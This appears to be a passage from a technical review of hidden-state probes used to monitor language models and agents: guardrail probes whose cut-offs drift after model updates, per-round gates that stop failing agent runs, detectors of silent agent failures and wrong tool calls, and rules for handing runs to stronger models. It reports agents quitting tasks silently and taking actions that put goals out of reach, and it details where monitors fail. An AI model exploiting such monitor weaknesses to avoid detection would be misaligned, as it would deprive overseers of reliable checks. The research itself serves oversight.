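After a model update, a probe's AUROC can stay almost the same while its cut-off flags far more or far fewer prompts than intended. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set cut-offs so that probes flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the models with newer public versions. The rate at least doubled or fell by at least half in 11 of 18 comparisons. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18. Scoring stored harmless prompts with the new model and resetting the cut-off restored the rate. Duan had repaired the ranking by fitting a map between the old and new hidden states of the same unlabelled prompts. In Shire and Kim's tests, such maps preserved AUROC, but the share of harmless prompts flagged often remained far from the target.

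Accuracy probes are harder to repair because an update to the model also changes their labels. A harmful prompt is still harmful after the update, but the new model may correctly answer a question that the old one got wrong. Stored grades are then out of date, so resetting the cut-off requires newly graded answers. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study of probes that predict the errors of a model that handles images and text. The study found that further training mostly shifted the scores and preserved their ranking, and that no correction based only on unlabelled scores can be calibrated for every update.

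There are few direct measurements of how accurate probes remain when a language model changes. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would get tasks right and applied them to later stages of the same model's training. One design kept an AUROC of about 0.75 up to the final stage, while the AUROC of a LoRA-based design fell from 0.67 to 0.56. Questions that are hard at one stage probably remain hard later, which would help any probe that detects difficulty stay accurate.

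Refitting a probe doesn't always restore its original accuracy. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) used a task like the earlier one, recalling which action a prompt assigns to a person. While a 7-billion-parameter model was being trained on code with rewards, a frozen probe's accuracy in naming the right action fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The accuracy of a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), probes for faulty tool calls, each trained on the model it was tested on, had an AUROC about 0.05 lower on models fine-tuned to use tools than on general ones.

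A probe's accuracy after a model change may also depend on the position it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined probes that detect who wrote a text. Probes that read the text itself lost little accuracy when moved from base to post-trained models. At the last position, where the answer forms, even probes trained on the post-trained model did worse than their base-model counterparts on at least one set of texts in four of six model families. Pre-generation probes read that position, so post-training may reduce their accuracy more.

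After any update beyond quantisation, a developer should therefore grade a new sample of answers and check the ranking and the cut-off separately. If 10% of delivered answers are wrong, a sample of 200 estimates that rate with a standard error of about two percentage points. Refitting may need no more data than that, judging by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia probes. The sample should include the system prompts, long inputs and follow-up messages that occur in use, because a refitted probe can look perfect on plain questions and still reverse its ranking under other instructions.

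## Probes that predict failure in multi-step agents

In each round of an agent's task, the acting model writes an action, such as a search or a purchase, and reads the result before choosing the next one. A probe can read a hidden state in every round, so a system can stop the run or defer the task well before there is a final answer to score.

The training label is usually the outcome of the whole task. If an agent has to buy a red shirt and buys a blue one, every round of that run is labeled a failure, even the rounds in which it searched sensibly. An earlier warning saves more tokens but is based on much less evidence. In a run of 20 equally long rounds, stopping after round 2 saves 90% of the tokens, while stopping after round 18 saves only 10%.

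False alarms also add up when a system checks the probe every round. Suppose each check is a gate that stops the run if the probe's score for failure is too high, and two gates each pass 98% of the runs that would have succeeded. Out of 1,000 such runs, each gate would stop 20. Together they would pass 98% of the runs if both would stop the same 20, and 96% if they would stop 20 different ones. The exact figure can't be calculated from their separate rates alone. With six such gates, the range is 88% to 98%.

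### A gate for each round

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, built a system that controls this combined rate. They tested it on TextCraft, a text game in which an agent crafts an item by following recipes, and WebShop, in which it finds and buys a product that matches a request. The acting models were Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B. Each model made eight attempts at each of 100 TextCraft tasks and four at each of 200 WebShop tasks, or 800 runs per game. The probes read the hidden state at the last token of each action. The method has five steps:

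1. For each of the first six rounds, train a logistic regression to predict failure from the runs still in progress. Score each run with a probe trained on other tasks.
2. Divide the tasks into three groups: 20% for setting cut-offs, 20% for choosing a combination of gates and 60% for testing.
3. Give each gate a budget, the share of successful runs it must pass: 85%, 90%, 95%, 98%, 99% or 100%. Six gates with six options make 46,656 combinations.
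4. For each combination, set every cut-off as strictly as its budget allows on the first group, then simulate the gates on the second.
5. Keep the combinations that pass at least the target share of successful runs plus two percentage points, and choose the one that saves the most tokens. If none qualifies, stop no runs.

The fourth step allows for luck. A gate that passes 58 of 60 successful runs has an observed rate of 97%, but a gate with a true rate of 90% would do this well about 5% of the time. Ruan and colleagues therefore use the Clopper–Pearson bound, the lowest true rate compatible with the observed count at 95% confidence, and require this bound to meet the budget.

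The table shows the share of generated tokens saved, averaged over 20 random divisions of the tasks. "Best single gate" means the system checks only once, in the round that works best.

| Game and model | Best single gate, 90% target | All gates, 90% target | All gates, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
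| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |

Stopping a random tenth of runs at the start would also keep about 90% of the successes and save about 10% of the tokens. The full system did much better than this baseline in every case, but a single gate did worse in two of the six cases. In the best case, keeping 90% of the successes with 39.8% of the tokens cuts the tokens per success by 56%.

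Searching over rounds helps because probes become predictive in different rounds across models and tasks. On TextCraft, the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.86 in round 1. On WebShop, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.59 and reached 0.90 in round 3. When the early signal is weak, moving a single gate to a later round makes it more accurate but leaves fewer tokens to save.

Ruan and colleagues also tried a classifier that used only the agent's visible behaviour: token probabilities, the length of the text so far and the number of error messages. With a 95% target, it saved 9.9% of the tokens for Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, compared with 41.6% for the probe, and it was weaker in the other five cases too. Adding these features to the hidden states gave no further gain. (The savings in the table come from this combined version, which performed about as well as the probe alone.)

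On a third and harder game, ALFWorld, the savings with a 95% target fell to 10.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. The smaller model succeeded in only 106 of 477 attempts, which left few successful runs for setting the cut-offs, and the system stopped almost none of its runs.

### How many successful runs a guarantee needs

The two-point margin makes it likely that the system meets its target, but it is no guarantee. In a separate test on TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, up to 4 of 20 divisions fell below the target with the margin and up to 12 without it. For a formal guarantee, a developer can fix all the gates and test them once on new runs. Suppose all n successful runs in this test survive. The lowest true rate p compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

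pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

With 114 successful runs, p is about 0.974. No higher target can be certified, however good the probe is, because even a system that never stops a run can pass at most all 114. A target of 0.98 needs 149 successful runs, and 0.99 needs 299. If the agent succeeds in one run out of five, getting 299 successes takes about 1,500 runs. The guarantee covers only tasks like those in the test.

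The same arithmetic limits the individual gates. A gate with a 99% budget needs 299 successes, but Ruan and colleagues set their cut-offs on only about 160 runs, so such a gate was in effect switched off.

Collecting the training runs also takes compute. If it takes as much as 800 ordinary runs and monitoring takes none, a system that saves 60.2% of tokens recovers that compute after about 1,330 further runs, and one that saves 24.7% recovers it after about 3,240. Ruan and colleagues did not measure the time or money that monitoring takes in a live system.

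### Hard tasks or failing runs

An early warning may reflect the difficulty of the task more than the state of the run. In Ruan and colleagues' data, at most 1% of the pairs used to compute a round-1 AUROC on TextCraft compare two runs of the same task, and at most 0.5% on WebShop. A probe could therefore reach an AUROC of 0.86 on TextCraft by recognising tasks with long recipes. The behavioural classifier did not read the task description, so comparing it with the probe doesn't show whether a text classifier could have done the same.

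*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* tests this on other agents. Its hidden-state data come from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), which trained probes to predict properties of an agent's program up to 50 steps ahead. Two mid-sized models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, made ten attempts at each of 500 software tasks. When the study compared only runs of the same task by the same model, every kind of early monitor, including the hidden-state probes, had an AUROC of about 0.50 to 0.55. The signal was stronger later in the run and for weaker agents.

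The same study replayed recorded runs with a fixed token budget. Stopping runs early helped only once within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Choosing which tasks to give more tokens worked better than stopping runs. This is compatible with Ruan and colleagues' savings, since recognising hopeless tasks also saves tokens, but it limits what a system should do next. If the system restarts the same model on a task it nearly always fails, the new run will probably fail too. Deferring the task to a stronger model makes more sense, and the system could do so before the first round.

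Results on long research tasks also give reason to doubt early warnings. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters as they searched the web for answers, using up to 80 tool calls per run. They tested self-reports and token probabilities but no probes. Halfway through a run, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60. At the end, the model's stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85.

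Li and colleagues attribute the late jump partly to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change such as "let me try a different approach". Low confidence during a search that the agent later abandons is weak evidence about the final answer. In their experiments, retrying runs that finished with low confidence worked better than intervening partway through. A probe on hidden states might detect something earlier, but it would have the same limitation if the agent hasn't yet found the approach it will follow.

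### Rules that read nothing

Failing runs often differ from successful ones in ways that can be detected without a model. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied silent failures in agents that serve simulated airline or shop customers. In a silent failure, the agent stops politely with the task unfinished, and no error appears.

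Their detector is a distance, not a trained probe. It takes the hidden state h at the last prompt token before each action and compares it with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of such states in successful runs:

z = √( (1/d) Σᵢ ((hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)² )

The highest z in a run is the run's score. The method needs successful runs but no labelled failures. On 660 runs, apparently all by Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROCs were:

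| Signal | Both | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Distance of the text from successful runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Judgement of Mistral-24B | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |
| Distance of the hidden states | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

Hidden states predicted failure clearly better than length and text similarity did. Their lead over the number of steps is less certain, and on airline tasks it is only 0.014. A longer run also has more chances to produce one unusual hidden state, so the highest score in a run partly measures its length. After Naagarajan and Streif removed the effect of transcript length, the AUROC fell to 0.679. On failures without any tool error it was 0.624, close to the lowest value the data could distinguish from chance.

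Text similarity was unreliable for a different reason, which is that its score depended on the model playing the customer. It scored 0.805 with GPT-4o and 0.547 with an open model, while the hidden-state score hardly changed. How well a monitor works from transcripts can therefore depend on the other participant in the conversation.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.787 still raises many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail and the cut-off is set so that the detector flags 10% of the successful runs. It then flags about 32 failed runs and 95 successful ones, so three quarters of the alerts are false. If only 10 of the 1,000 runs fail, 94% of the alerts are false. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the scores to decide which runs a person reviews first.

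Simple rules that ignore a run's content identify the step where it went wrong more accurately than the hidden-state method. In three sets of Llama runs, always naming the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, compared with 31%, 53% and 12% for the hidden-state method. The rule does well because of how failures are labeled. When an agent gives up, no single step causes the failure, so by convention the label goes to the point where it gave up, usually the end of the run. On failures where the researchers could confirm a decisive step by replaying the run, the last-step rule's accuracy fell to near chance.

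Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, trained probes to find the failing step in transcripts written by other agents. On the shorter transcripts, a probe on Qwen 7B was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the best method of prompting the same model. They compared the probe only with prompts, but Naagarajan and Streif report that always naming the first step is right about 16% of the time on the same collection, so the probe does more than exploit position. Prompting GPT-5.6 Terra gave 52.4%, so a system that can call a strong model may not need the probe. Finding the failing step could help whoever takes over a task to resume from the right place.

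### Incorrect tool calls

A system can also check each action as the agent takes it. Each label marks whether one tool call was correct, so the probe doesn't have to forecast the rest of the run. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* trained linear probes on the last token of tool calls by 18 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The errors ranged from broken syntax, which ordinary software can detect, to plausible but wrong values, which it usually can't.

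For models that got more than 80% of their calls right, AUROC was mostly above 0.80. It was about 0.06 higher for 70-billion-parameter models than for roughly 8-billion-parameter models. Probes trained on some types of error also detected others, often with an AUROC above 0.75. Slides for *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues) give results for individual models, which vary more than the averages suggest. CoALM-8B scored 0.910, while the larger CoALM-70B scored 0.840. Each test set contained only about 20 to 40 wrong calls, so a single score has a standard error of roughly 0.05.

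The programming language may account for part of the signal. Llama-3.3-70B got at least 95% of its Python calls right, but only 58% of its Java calls and 76% of its JavaScript calls. From its accuracy figures, flagging every Java and JavaScript call would give an AUROC of about 0.77, well below the probe's 0.916 in the slides. For Ministral-8B, the same rule would give about 0.72, and the difference from the probe's 0.759 is within the noise. Recognising the language would also help a probe transfer between types of error, because the language stays the same.

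Catching most wrong calls means interrupting many correct ones. To detect 90% of the errors, the probes flagged about 34% of correct calls for the largest models and 50% to 60% for those with about 8 billion parameters. If 100 of 1,000 calls are wrong, a system with a 70-billion-parameter model would flag 90 wrong calls and about 306 correct ones. That may be acceptable if a flag triggers a quick automatic check, but not if a person has to review each flagged call.

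### Stopping a run or handing it over

Ruan and colleagues' system gives up on a task when it stops a run. Deferral can still rescue the task, so a false alarm need not cost the success. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a rule for this choice. At step t of T, the acting model should hand over if its chance of success p is below

q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

Here q is the chance that the stronger model succeeds, γ is the penalty for handing over, L is the penalty for a wrong final answer, and κ is the penalty for each further step. The first two terms are the familiar cut-off for deferring a single answer. The third is new and accounts for the steps needed to finish the run. If an abandoned task is as bad as a failed one, setting q and γ to zero gives the rule that the agent should abandon the task when p is below (T − t)κ/L.

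The cut-offs for abandoning a run and for handing it over can be far apart. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.1 for finishing the run and 0.2 for handing it over, and the stronger model succeeds 80% of the time. The system should abandon a run only if its chance of success is below 10%, but should hand it over if the chance is below 70%. It should therefore continue a run with a 40% chance if the only alternative is to give up, but hand it over if the stronger model is available. A target such as keeping 90% of successful runs doesn't suit deferral, because it ignores what happens to the runs that the system interrupts.

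The formula compares handing over now with finishing the run, but omits the option of waiting for more evidence. In Shaikh's simulation, where each step added little loss, a system using the formula handed over 68% of queries, most of them at the first token, and its final answers were 93.4% accurate. With a rule that included the value of waiting, the system handed over 40% and reached 96.0% accuracy. When the system uses the formula's cut-off, errors in p raise the expected loss by at most L times the average error.

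Shaikh's test of Bayesian self-escalation on real models used no hidden states. A logistic regression predicted success from running averages of three output signals: token entropy, token probability and the gap between the top two tokens. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B wrote short Python programs for 257 tasks and could hand over to the 7B version partway through. The AUROC for predicting success rose from 0.51 at the start of a program to 0.76 at the end. With a fixed cut-off, the system reached about 75% accuracy with 30% fewer tokens than a system that waited for each program to finish. Those totals count tokens from both models equally, although a 7B token takes nearly five times as much computation. The test covered only handovers within single answers, which averaged about 60 tokens, so it does not show how the rule would work for an agent with many rounds.

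The 7B model solved 81% of all tasks but only 56% (54 of 97) of those the small model failed. Using 0.81 for q would therefore overstate the benefit of handing over the tasks the small model is most likely to fail.

Whether a failing run can be rescued also depends on what the agent has already done. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs and found that the agent had taken an action that put the goal out of reach in only 11.1% of them. In the rest, the task was still possible, so someone taking over at the end could have completed it. On a newer version of the same benchmark, GPT-4.1 took such harmful actions in 63% of its failed runs on shop tasks and 87% on telecom tasks. In those runs, a warning has to come before the harmful action.

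### Asking another model for help

Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, tested a milder form of deferral, in which a student model asks a teacher a question and then continues its own work. The students, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and Olmo-3-7B, worked on mathematics problems. At a checkpoint, the student drafts several questions. A small neural network takes the student's hidden states before and after each draft as input and predicts how often the student would reach the right answer. If the lowest prediction is 0.6 or less, the student sends the question with the highest prediction to the teacher and rewrites its last step using the reply.

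In one version, a separate model that grades reasoning steps chose the checkpoints. The system then asked for help on 14% of attempts, and 51.4% of these would otherwise have ended in a wrong answer. When the system checked after every five steps, it asked for help on 29% of attempts, and only 29.7% of these would have ended in a wrong answer. So much of the selectivity came from the grader, and frequent checks gave the probe more chances to raise a false alarm.

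The teacher's help did about as much harm as good. In the more selective version, Luo, Dahan and Zhu's figures imply that accuracy rose by about 7.4 percentage points on the attempts that were heading for a wrong answer and fell by about 7.4 points on the others, for a net gain of 0.2 points. In most tests the teacher was the same model as the student, so its replies added no outside knowledge, and the interruption may have led the student to reconsider correct work. When Qwen3-14B taught the 1.7B model, the results improved slightly with the outside grader but were worse than self-teaching with checks at fixed intervals. Even with a good signal for when to get help, the student may not use the reply well. Letting the stronger model finish the task avoids that problem.

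### Small models and larger agents

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Ruan and colleagues tested models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters in games of at most 20 rounds. Naagarajan and Streif's main result comes from an 8-billion-parameter model that succeeded in 64 of 660 runs, and their 70-billion-parameter test had only 11 successes, too few to show an effect of model size. The tool-call probes were tested on models of up to 70 billion parameters, but only on single, clearly specified calls.

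Tool-call probes worked better on larger models, but early signs of a failing run were weaker in stronger agents. A stronger agent also produces plenty of successful runs for certifying a high target but fewer failures for training the probe. Because failures are rarer, a larger share of alerts will be false at the same false-alarm rate.

None of these studies trained a probe on the hidden states of a frontier agent. Such agents read web pages and tool outputs that an attacker may have written. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) examines whether probes trained on ordinary runs still work in that setting. A company could test its own agent by running each task several times, training a probe on some tasks, and measuring within-task AUROC on the others at each round. It would also need to hand some flagged runs to a person or a stronger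 model and count how many they rescue.
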